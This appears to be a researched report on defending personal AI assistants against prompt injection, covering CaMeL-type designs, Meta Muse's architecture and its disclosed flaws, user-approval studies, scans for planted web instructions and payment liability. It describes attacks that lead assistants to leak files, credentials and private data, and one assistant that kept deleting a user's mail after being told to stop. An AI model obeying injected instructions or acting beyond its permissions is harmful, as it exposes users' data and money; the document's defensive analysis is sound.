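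Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, catches some problems earlier by checking the program before any tool runs. It works out the possible paths through the program and tests them against the rules. If a path could send a message to an untrusted recipient, CaMeLoT describes the problem to the privileged model, which rewrites the program. This avoids using time and model calls on a program that would fail at its last step.

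CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a certain action, whereas CaMeL checks each action separately. It still needs CaMeL's checks for details that are unknown until the program runs, and because it simplifies loops, it may block harmless programs. It can use a language model to help derive some rules from the user's request, which saves effort, but a misreading of the request could produce a wrong rule.

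### Simpler designs with the same aim

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* restricts what an assistant can do in a session instead of tracking every value. An assistant built on CaMeL has all three powers in Meta's rule, but no single model in it has all three. The privileged model acts without reading untrusted input, which goes to a quarantined model that cannot act.

Meta also allows an assistant to exchange one power for another during a session. For example, it could search the web for a clinic's opening hours, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening the user's medical records. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages are still in the model's context. If the assistant could communicate again, an instruction in one of those pages could make it send the records out.

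Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, all based on the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that developers can make a general-purpose assistant reliably safe with current models, so each pattern gives up some flexibility:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through outside content |
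| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the text of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model examines each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get one document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | Willison's two models | Falsify a value or a summary |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Falsify values that the rules allow |
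| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's words before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

The first pattern would suit an assistant that only switches lights or starts the heating. Such an assistant never needs to read a calendar entry, so an entry cannot influence it. The second pattern could handle the dentist's appointment, but without CaMeL's record of sources it could not tell whether a recipient came from the user's contacts or from an invitation.

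Separating the models does little good if text passes freely between them. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a version in which one agent reads untrusted content and gives a structured summary to a second agent, which has the dangerous tools. Injected content still got into 63.7% of the summaries. The structured format kept the second agent from acting on it in those tests, but the paper acknowledges that an attacker might write instructions that fit the format. CaMeL's privileged model would not see the summary.

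### Spoken requests

CaMeL's protection assumes that the request comes from the user. Willison made the same assumption in 2023 and warned that it fails if someone tricks the user into pasting in an attacker's text. If the assistant listens through a microphone in a shared kitchen, the assumption can fail without any trick. If a guest says, "Email Sam the dates of our holiday," the privileged model will write a program to do so. Sam may well be in the owner's contacts, in which case the recipient rule will allow the email even though the owner didn't ask for it.

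A backdoor in the speech recogniser would have the same effect, because CaMeL would treat any words the backdoor added as part of the user's trusted request.

CaMeL suits recordings and phone calls better than a live microphone. With a recording or call, the assistant knows which sound comes from outside and can send it only to a quarantined model. A live microphone is harder to handle because it may pick up the user's command and a voice from the television together.

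Wang and colleagues note that methods for separating trusted instructions from data need an "additional binding step" before they can work with audio. This step would presumably have to link each spoken instruction to a person and to what that person may order. Some existing software can distinguish speech addressed to the device from background conversation, but a guest who speaks directly to the assistant would pass that test. As described earlier, recognising speakers by their voices helps only to a limited extent. Liu and colleagues add that assistants often serve several people or passing visitors, who cannot all be expected to register their voices.

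Boundary laundering could also occur in assistants such as GPT-Live, when one model passes a transcript of the conversation to another. Multi-CaMeL addresses this by keeping the labels attached when data moves between agents, but sound from a microphone arrives without a label.

Researchers have built designs like CaMeL for text and computer screens, but there seems to be no published version for voice. A voice version could give each request rights that depend on how it arrived. A request typed on the owner's unlocked phone could use every tool, while one heard in the kitchen could set a timer or read out the weather but would need a tap on the phone to send an email. This would require a new kind of label, because CaMeL labels the values in a program but trusts the program itself.

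The tap would also let the owner check the email on a screen. But people often speak to an assistant because their hands are busy, and they would have to stop and pick up their phone for the tasks they most wanted to delegate.

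## Meta's Muse: a safety design and the flaws found after launch

Meta's personal assistant, Muse, already asks for approval on a screen outside the conversation, much as a careful voice version of CaMeL would have to. Muse phones businesses, reads its users' email, manages their calendars and buys things for them. Meta launched it in the United States on September 8, 2026, as a phone app and a website. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) describes the launch as a bet that more people will adopt AI agents they find simple to use and can trust.

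On launch day, Meta vice president Sheasha (2026) explained the design at length in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* to help readers judge how far to trust it. Within eleven weeks, four sets of flaws had become public. Muse is therefore a good test of how useful a published safety design is to the people who rely on it.

### A separate computer for each user

Each Muse user gets a virtual machine, software that acts like a separate computer but shares physical hardware with other users' machines. It runs Linux, has its own browser, and stores the user's files and the credentials for connected accounts. Some data has to leave the virtual machine, for instance when the agent sends a request to Meta's language model.

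Within each virtual machine, Meta puts the agent, its tools and the user's working files in a container, a closed-off area with its own file system and network connection. Sheasha calls this container the runtime cell. Meta expects the cell to process untrusted input and assumes that an attacker may take over the agent inside it, so administrator rights in the cell give no administrator rights outside it. Meta also blocks some of the requests that programs normally make to the kernel, the core of the operating system, because a flaw in the kernel could let an attacker out of the cell.

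The protections run outside the cell. Classifiers check all of the language model's inputs and outputs for injected instructions and other threats. A separate store holds the real passwords and access tokens. A program called Sentinel controls what leaves the machine. eChai Ventures' *Founder Notes AI* quotes Meta calling it "the sole permission authority" for actions on connected services and for all outgoing traffic.

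### One request through the system

Suppose a user types, "Accept the time in the plumber's email and pay the deposit." Meta's description implies roughly this sequence:

1. The phone app sends the request directly to the user's virtual machine, where the agent adds it to the context.
2. The agent sends the context to the language model, and the classifiers check both the input and the output.
3. The model requests the plumber's email. The agent has only a stand-in for the mail account's access token, and Sentinel replaces it with the real one as the request leaves the machine.
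4. The email enters the context. The classifiers see it when the agent next calls the model.
5. The model requests a reply, a calendar entry and a payment. Sentinel looks for an existing permission that covers each one.
6. If no permission fits, Sentinel asks the user for approval in the app and blocks the action until it gets an answer.

Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, lists money transfers, purchases and emails among the actions that need approval.

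If the plumber's email contained a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, the classifiers might catch it. If they missed it and the model followed it, Sentinel should still find no permission for the stranger's address and ask the user. The question does not pass through the model, so the attacker cannot reword it. Yair's attack on Gemini worked because the assistant could word the question itself, a weakness that Meta's design removes.

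But in Muse, the same model reads the plumber's email and chooses the next action, whereas CaMeL separates commands from data. Muse also has all three powers that Meta's own Rule of Two advises developers not to combine without supervision, so its safety depends heavily on Sentinel's permissions. An attacker could try to stay within them. If the user has let Muse write to the plumber freely, an injected sentence might get it to add the dates of the family's holiday to the reply, and the permissions would allow both the recipient and the type of action.

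A permitted connection can also carry a great deal of data. In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026) asked Muse to archive all the files it could see and send them to James's own Google Drive. Muse delivered an archive that unpacked to 6.8 gigabytes. It appeared to contain the whole file system of Muse's environment, including memory files, the agent's logs and SSH key files, which programs use to log in to other computers. James did not break out of the container, and the data went to its owner. The result still gives an idea of how much an attacker could take after getting control of the agent and finding a destination that Sentinel allows.

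### What Meta offers as evidence

Sheasha lists three kinds of testing: use by Meta's own employees, simulated attacks, and a private programme that paid outside researchers to find flaws. Meta also trained the model to be aware of prompt injection. Sheasha's summary gives no attack success rates, so readers cannot compare Muse with Claude or Gemini. Mathrubhumi reports that injection attacks occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in tests before launch, but does not give a rate.

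The figures Meta did publish are the rewards it offers for reporting flaws. On launch day it opened its reward programme to everyone, with up to $300,000 for the most serious flaws and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. These amounts are some evidence that Meta was confident in Muse's security, since a company that expected attacks to be as easy as those on the undefended Gemini would be unlikely to offer so much. The evidence is weak, though, because "up to" lets Meta pay far less.

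Meta has acknowledged the design's limits. Sheasha expects Muse to make mistakes and to be attacked through the data it reads, and the design is meant to limit the damage. eChai Ventures quotes Meta as acknowledging that "prompt injection remains an open problem in the industry". The virtual machine also does not shut out Meta itself. Company policy forbids employees to look at users' data in Muse, but an executive acknowledged that they technically could.

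### Escapes from the virtual machine, found before launch

The earliest known flaws were in the barrier between users' virtual machines and Meta's own systems. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports from internal posts and an anonymous Meta source that engineers found several ways to break out of a Muse virtual machine in the weeks before launch. Some used flaws in the Linux software that divides one physical computer into many virtual ones, and at least one was related to an exploit found in that software in July.

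An attacker would have needed a Muse account and the skill to exploit such a flaw, but would not have had to deceive a victim. Koebler's source said at least one of the flaws could have exposed sensitive internal Meta databases. An escape can also give an attacker access to other users' virtual machines.

Meta began urgent repairs on August 27, less than two weeks before the launch. Engineers reduced the number of systems that Muse's agents could reach and restricted the network addresses they could connect to. In an internal post, three Meta executives attributed the repairs partly to "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes" (KVM is the Linux software in question). They wrote that the work took a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after people began connecting their accounts.

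Koebler presents the specific flaws as fixed before launch and notes that such a security push is not necessarily unusual for a major product. The anonymous source, however, described "half-baked protections" and said that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. The internal posts confirm the rush, but the prediction of a breach comes from one person's account of what colleagues think. A Meta spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

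### A hidden setting in the Mac app

Two weeks after launch, the Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle published a working attack on Muse's Mac app and urged people not to install it. Tech Times UK's *'I'd Never Use Muse'* (2026) explains that the app had an undocumented setting for the address it sent dictated speech to. Any program running under the user's account could change that address without administrator rights.

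After that, when the user clicked the microphone button and dictated a request as usual, the recording went to the attacker's server instead of Meta's. The attacker could keep the recording and insert false instructions into Muse. The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) adds that the attacker could steal the session token, which keeps the user logged in.

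Muse would presumably treat the false instructions as the user's own words. Krčo and colleagues' backdoored speech recogniser had the same effect, but that attack required tampering with a model's training, while Wardle only had to change one line in the settings.

The attacker must already be able to run programs on the victim's Mac, and someone with that much access can do plenty of harm without Muse. But Wardle argues that Muse may have wider access than malware normally gets, because users can allow it to use their files, microphone, camera, location and calendar. An attacker who takes over Muse may gain the same access.

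In a later demonstration, Wardle also used a compromised Mac to send tasks to the Muse app on a linked iPhone. Tech Times UK reports that these tasks could retrieve the phone's location, scan for nearby Bluetooth devices, and read contacts, calendars and reminders. Muse drafted text messages but did not send them silently, perhaps because the iPhone's own software prevented it.

Meta knew of the flaw by September 22 but had not commented or released a fix, according to *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The Hacker News mentioned the flaw again in November without saying whether Meta had fixed it, so its current status is unclear.

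### A report to the reward programme

A few days after Wardle's disclosure, the technology publication The Information revealed another flaw, which an outside researcher had reported through Meta's reward programme. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of the story. The flaw could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine and exposed sensitive personal information. The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026) attributes the details to internal incident reports.

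Reuters' summary describes the effect of the flaw but not how the attack worked. The attacker may have needed a malicious message, a careless click by the user or only a technical exploit, and each would require a very different fix.

Meta reportedly responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. A warning does not repair the underlying fault, which Meta may or may not have fixed separately. The warning would help most if the attack depended on something users do, such as approving an action or giving Muse access to an account, but users would still have to recognise an attack that Muse's own defences had missed.

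### From a web page to the stored passwords

The most complete attack came from the security company NebuSec, which published its results on November 20. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the attacker only needed the agent to open a malicious page. The page could then alter the user's past conversations and Muse's stored memories or send them to an outside server, and the user saw no request for approval.

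The researchers also combined two software flaws, one in the browser that Muse uses for tasks such as turning web pages into PDFs and one in the Linux kernel. Together, the flaws gave the researchers full control of the user's virtual machine, including the saved files, the credential store and Sentinel.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, lists three weaknesses in the chain, with the browser first, while The Hacker News describes the theft of conversations before the browser flaw. Neither account makes clear whether the page first misled the language model with text or attacked the browser directly. The later steps were certainly technical, and training the model to resist injected instructions would not have prevented them.

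NebuSec said that the attack succeeded even though each of Muse's controls worked as designed. Browsing may explain how this happened in the first theft. An assistant that opens unfamiliar web pages has to send requests to unfamiliar servers, and the address in a request can contain stolen text. Muse could hardly look anything up if Sentinel asked for approval each time, so the rules probably allowed some of these requests.

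The second stage was possible because Meta had placed Sentinel and the credentials outside the agent's container but inside the same virtual machine, so they shared a kernel with the agent. An attacker who takes over a shared kernel can bypass the isolation between containers. Blocking risky requests to the kernel made an escape harder, but one usable flaw was still enough to allow it.

The experiment did not affect real users, and the researchers did not break into the shared server or anyone else's virtual machine. NebuSec says Muse's team fixed all the weaknesses before publication. Meta had not publicly confirmed this or commented on the work when The Hacker News published its article. It is not known whether anyone used the flaws to steal data before they were fixed.

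### Mostly ordinary software faults

Hidden instructions that mislead a model are the main danger for which Meta prepared Muse's users, but the flaws reported since launch mostly had other causes:

| Flaw | Type of problem | Relevant part of the design |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes found before launch | Ordinary faults in Linux software | The wall around each virtual machine, which had the faults itself |
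| Dictation setting on the Mac | An ordinary fault that let an attacker insert false commands | Sentinel's approvals, for actions without an existing permission |
| Report to the reward programme | Unclear | The wall around the user's virtual machine |
| NebuSec's web page | Ordinary faults, possibly with hidden instructions at the start | Sentinel for the first theft; the container for the rest |

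The only reports of hidden instructions getting past the guardrails on their own concern Meta's tests before launch. The lack of other reports doesn't show that such attacks are rare, because researchers who look for software faults tend to find those instead, and a successful injection leaves no broken code as evidence.

Some of these faults, such as a flaw that exposes Meta's databases, would be serious whether or not the rented machine ran an AI agent. The assistant's permissions matter more in the other cases. If a photo-editing app sent its dictation to the wrong server, the attacker would get some recordings, but with Muse the attacker could also give orders to a program that may have access to the user's mail, calendar and phone. Similarly, a malicious page in an ordinary browser would not be near a store of private conversations with an assistant, unless the user had an assistant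 open in another tab.

Different choices could have limited the damage. Meta could check that dictation goes only to its own servers, and store the address where other programs cannot change it. Opening web pages in a temporary virtual machine that holds no memories or conversations would leave little for a malicious page to steal. If Sentinel and the credentials were on a separate machine, an attacker who had taken over the first kernel would still have to find a way into the second machine. Running additional machines for its users would cost Meta more and probably make Muse slower.

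None of these changes would stop an inserted command that stays within the user's existing permissions. To counter the Mac attack, Muse could require approval on the phone for sensitive actions that begin with dictation on the computer. That would help only if the attacker could not also use the stolen session to give the approval. Wardle's control of a linked iPhone suggests that Meta should test this carefully.

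### Isolation against too much access

Meta has a reasonable case for its approach. It assumed from the start that attackers would sometimes control the agent, so it gave each user a separate machine to keep one successful attack from exposing everyone. NebuSec's results support that decision, because even full control of one machine did not give the researchers anyone else's data. But the results do not show that the outer barrier is secure. NebuSec stopped at that barrier, and Meta's own engineers had found several flaws in it less than three months earlier.

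Meta has also been more open about its design than Google about some of Gemini's safeguards, which Yair had to infer from the assistant's behaviour. Outsiders can look for weak points in a published design, and the rewards give them a reason to tell Meta first. According to NebuSec, this worked, because the flaws were fixed before the public heard about them.

Meta has been much less open about failures. The public learned about the escapes from 404 Media and about the reward-programme flaw from The Information. For the Mac flaw and NebuSec's attack, users had to rely on the researchers' accounts. Someone deciding whether to connect a bank account can read how Sentinel is supposed to work but cannot look up which flaws Meta has repaired or when.

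The critics' objection would remain even if Meta published all of this. Wardle thinks an assistant with so much access is too attractive a target, and Willison's lethal trifecta is a more general form of the same objection. Meta makes a similar point on its reward programme's website, where, according to Koebler, it says it takes break-ins seriously because Muse has access to its users' most private information and can act in their name.

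Muse differs from a phone, where people already keep their mail, photos and banking apps together. A phone does not read a stranger's email and decide what to do next, and its apps are largely closed off from each other. Muse is useful because it works across those divisions, for example by finding an invoice in the mail, checking the calendar and making the payment.

Users can restore some of the divisions by connecting fewer accounts. If a user connects only a calendar, an attacker who gets as far as NebuSec did could reach conversations and a calendar credential, but not the user's mail or money. The drawback is that Muse couldn't pay the plumber. Meta could keep such features and still limit access by giving each task its own temporary agent with only the accounts it needs, although the credentials would also have to stay out of that agent's reach if an attacker took over its machine.

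## What users would need in order to delegate: surveys, approval habits and recorded attacks

Muse's users decide how far to trust it when they choose which accounts to connect. Surveys can measure how willing people are to hand over a task, but not whether they have good reason to. To judge that, users would need evidence about how well people supervise assistants, what attackers have done outside demonstrations, and who pays when an assistant does something its user never asked for.

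### Which tasks people would hand over

The best survey on delegation, Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), asked 4,073 US adults how comfortable they would be with an AI agent doing five financial tasks "without needing your approval each time". NORC at the University of Chicago conducted it in September and October 2025, drawing respondents from a randomly recruited panel. About a third (32%) were comfortable with an agent moving money between their own accounts to avoid fees. Sixty-four percent were uncomfortable with it buying routine products when supplies ran low, and 74% with it applying for a loan or credit card.

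Only 1% of respondents said they had used a financial service of this kind, and most of those described ordinary automation, such as overdraft protection.

YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* reports a June 2026 survey that asked 1,126 US adult citizens from its opt-in panel what they would let AI do without human oversight. Only 28% said they would definitely or probably let it handle their calls and messages, including replying, although this was one of the two most popular tasks on the list.

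The figures for calendars come from commercial sources. QuestionPro, which sells survey software, found that about a quarter of consumers would let AI manage a calendar. The trade publication PYMNTS surveyed 2,113 US adults and found that roughly 30% were willing to let an assistant handle certain personal tasks alone, such as organising schedules.

| Task | Share willing | Survey |
|---|---|---|
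| Moving money between one's own accounts, without approval each time | 32% | Consumer Reports |
| Handling calls and messages, without human oversight | 28% | YouGov |
| Negotiating the price of a major purchase, without human oversight | 28% | YouGov |
| Managing a calendar | 25% | QuestionPro |
| Scheduling appointments | 25% | QuestionPro |
| Paying bills | 19% | QuestionPro |

The questions differ too much to compare closely, but none of these tasks appeals to more than about a third of people. Willingness to delegate varies greatly with age. Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control* cites a February 2026 Ipsos survey in which 27% of Generation Z, but only 4% of Generation X, would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval.

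In YouGov's survey, 52% of people who used AI at least daily said they would let it negotiate a major purchase, compared with 8% of those who never used it. Experience may have taught daily users that AI is reliable, or people who already trusted it may have become daily users.

Frequent use does not seem to make people better informed about AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents. But when asked to judge 12 statements about AI, daily users were right 49% of the time and the whole sample 48%.

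### What consumers approve

In the Consumer Reports survey, 45% said that approving each action beforehand would make them more comfortable with a financial agent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people use this kind of control. The 113 participants, US residents who did not work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for those tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages. The assistant overstepped by itself in this study, without an attacker.

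Yan compared three ways of giving permission. Some participants approved or refused each action themselves. Others had a language model approve routine actions and refer the rest to them. The remaining participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

Participants who decided on every action stopped 60% of the unnecessary ones. The model in the second design did its part perfectly, referring all seven to the user, but people then approved 46% of them. Those who had set their own rules stopped only 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and when the questions came they usually said yes:

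| Action beyond the task | Approved by people who decided on every action | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
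| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

The last column exaggerates the difference somewhat, because people who had chosen "never" for a category were not shown the question. The groups were also small (34 and 35 people), and Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later, without random assignment. But setting rules did not make people stricter, and although it cut the average number of questions from 18 to about 11, it did not reliably save them time.

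Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might welcome a call to the airport that they hadn't thought to request. But a third of those who decided on every action let the assistant read private messages it didn't need, which is harder to explain. They might have been more careful with their own messages, since nothing in the simulation was real. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

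### What programmers approve

Companies have far more data on programmers, whose coding assistants ask permission to run commands on their computers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and, at some point in each session, changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had been.

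The testers had no work of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing most permission requests with this automated check. It made the check the default for many coding users in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. A default for people who use Claude for other things is therefore now based partly on evidence about programmers.

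Outside the experiment, Anthropic found that 62% of the programmers it studied had either turned approval requests off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands of this type. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how such habits develop, based on interviews with 12 regular users of AI. One checked the system's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

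The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with an assistant that sometimes made mistakes. Participants easily found mistakes that caused a visible failure, but when faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed the fault and remained confident. Most attacks on a calendar assistant would resemble the second case, because the user still gets a normal answer about the day's meetings.

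### Whether people notice an attack

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are You Sure?*, using assistants that had been tampered with. They recruited 303 participants online, who were mostly young, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Each participant did three of nine tasks. In the email task, a malicious message made the assistant send out private information and delete the evidence. In the secretary task, the assistant leaked private details from an unrelated job while booking appointments and travel.

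Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The noticing rate was 8.6% with only a general warning at the start, 20% with a reminder beside every answer, and 25% with an alert that interrupted the user when the assistant's output was suspicious. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified what had happened.

These rates may be lower than they would be at home, because the tutorial encouraged participants to concentrate on the task and the mailbox was not theirs. In the email task, the assistant had also removed much of what a careful person might have found, though an attacker would presumably do the same.

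Li and colleagues also argue that technical experts are more vulnerable than other people because they trust the process and check only the result. The evidence for this is weak. Among participants given the general warning, experts noticed 6.8% of attacks and others noticed 9.6%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that expertise did not help. Knowing that a task was risky did not help either. Participants rated the medical task as having the most serious consequences, yet noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

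Bad experiences seem to change attitudes more than ability. Participants who had run into trouble with AI before said they trusted it less and checked it more often, but they were almost as confident as other participants that they could spot a problem.

### Instructions planted on public web pages

If users seldom notice attacks, the danger depends heavily on how many attackers there are. In April 2026, Google reported on a search for injected instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers first looked for typical phrases, and many of the matches were articles about prompt injection. They then had Gemini judge whether each phrase was out of place, and checked the results by hand.

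Most of the real instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business, requests for AI systems to stay away, or guidance on how to summarise the page. Google found a small number that aimed to steal data and several that would delete a user's files. These were crude and mostly looked like experiments by individual website owners. The number of malicious instructions grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could be a few pages or many.

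A day earlier, the security company Forcepoint had published a more alarming report, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. It describes ten web pages, including one with detailed instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal and another that directs assistants to a donation link. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using the technique. The report documents the text on the pages but does not identify any assistant that obeyed it or anyone who lost money.

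Several of the ten look less like crime than Sewani's labels suggest. One blogger wanted AI summaries to credit him by name and mention cows. Another page, classed as an attempt to steal a password-like key, also told AI systems not to reveal "the flag", the usual term for the secret players look for in hacking contests, so the page may have been a puzzle.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger count, which covered 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. A few templates accounted for most of the instructions, and about 70% were in parts of the page's code that browsers do not display.

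Khodayari and colleagues also measured how often models followed the hidden instructions. In 5,200 tests on 13 models, the highest rate was 8%, among smaller models given the page as plain text. The rate was lower when the page kept its structure, which helps a model tell a hidden comment from an article. This is the most reassuring evidence so far, but it covers only instructions that were already on the web, most of them recycled. Google's tests on Gemini showed that an attacker can do much better by practising on the target.

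By October, researchers had enough material from working websites to make it the main part of *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of 38,675 pairs of attacked and harmless pages. They found that models sometimes follow an instruction during a task even though they can identify it as an injection, and that even strong detectors flag many harmless pages.

In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents through indirect prompt injection. This is evidence of intent, which Google's scan had mostly not found, but it doesn't show that criminals have stolen anything with these tools.

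All of these searches covered the public web, but the attacks on Gemini came through invitations, emails and phone notifications, which only the sender, the recipient and the companies that carry them can examine. Google said in 2025 that real attacks were exceedingly rare but gave no figures. Victims' complaints are a poor substitute for those figures if Li and colleagues are right that few people notice an attack.

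Assistants also cause harm without an attacker. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an assistant to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. Anthropic reviewed coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% of these sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The flagged sessions were unusual, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

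### Who pays for an unauthorised action

Consumer Reports asked who should be most responsible if an AI agent made a harmful financial decision without the customer's specific approval. Thirty-three percent chose the financial company that provided the agent, 25% chose whichever of the financial and technology companies was more at fault, 6% chose the technology company, and 6% chose the customer.

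US payment law is less clear. Under Regulation E, the federal rule for debit cards and electronic bank transfers, the bank bears most of the loss from an unauthorised transfer if the consumer reports it promptly. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer has given the means of access, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

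Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant pay a stranger. The user could argue that the attacker started the transfer without authority. The bank could reply that the user had connected the account to the assistant, which then made the payment. The rule refers to a "person" and does not specify how to treat software that a third party has manipulated.

Credit cards offer somewhat stronger protection, since federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. That limit does not apply if the person or system using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A shop that had spent months filling orders from a customer's assistant might argue that the assistant had apparent authority.

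The user's position is even weaker if the assistant asked first and the user said yes. In Yan's rule-setting group, participants had approved 133 of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead. If these had been real payments, most would probably have counted as authorised. Approving out of habit can therefore fail to prevent a loss and also leave the user to bear it. A user who was tricked into saying yes, as in the attack on Gemini's notifications, would have a better argument but would need a record of what the assistant had said aloud.

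Payment rules don't protect someone whose assistant deletes mail or reveals where the family is on holiday. That person would have to claim against the assistant's provider, whose terms of service usually limit its liability. OpenAI's terms of December 2024, for example, capped its liability at $100 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever was greater.

### Which conditions have evidence behind them

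Consumer Reports also asked what would make people more comfortable with a financial agent. The most popular answers were being able to reach a human who could stop it (47%), approving each action (45%), being fully reimbursed for mistakes (44%) and being able to undo actions easily (43%). Fewer people chose tests for accuracy (39%), and a quarter said that nothing would make them comfortable. These answers only show what would reassure people, and people do a poor job of approving individual actions.

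The evidence is strongest for narrow permissions. CaMeL and similar designs stopped nearly all attacks in tests, though Muse's flaws showed that faults in ordinary software can undermine such limits. Yan's results suggest that providers should set the limits rather than leave users to write them. Participants chose "never" for only 16 of 140 rules, but those 16 blocked 31 unnecessary actions without a request for approval. A provider could start with strict limits on deleting, publishing and reading private data, and let users relax them for a particular task.

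Approval might also work better if assistants asked for it less often and covered more actions in each request. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. Many of those rejections probably concern how to write the program rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans and disagree with some of them.

The argument for making actions reversible is based more on common sense than on measurement. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it. Users can undo a mistake only if they notice it in time, so an assistant that keeps deleted mail for a month protects them better than one that offers an "undo" button for ten seconds.

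The same practitioners wanted to work out afterwards what an agent had done. A readable log would help with this and with payment disputes, but there is little reason to expect people to read one while everything seems to be going well. A programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' study reported looking at what the assistant was doing only when it wasn't working. Since visible failures got people's attention, a short notice about an unusual action, such as the first email to a new address, would probably help them catch more problems than a complete transcript would.

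Anthropic repaired its automated check after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it and shared the attacks that got through. The repaired check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a set that Anthropic had never seen. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 injection attempts against each of several coding assistants. None succeeded against three Claude models with the automated check, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar check.

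Those results can help someone choose a coding assistant, but they have limits. Anthropic commissioned both tests, and Trajectory Labs used attacks prepared against an older Claude model rather than adapting them to each product. Trajectory Labs also left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Someone who wants an assistant to answer messages or make calls would need a comparable test of those tasks, including spoken attacks, with the number of attempts stated.

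Compensating users for unauthorised payments would give providers a reason to find out how safe their assistants are. A provider that refunded these payments would have to investigate and count them, and if it published the counts, users could learn how often attacks succeed outside demonstrations. Compensation would not stop an attack, though, and a promise to pay is not evidence that an assistant is safe.
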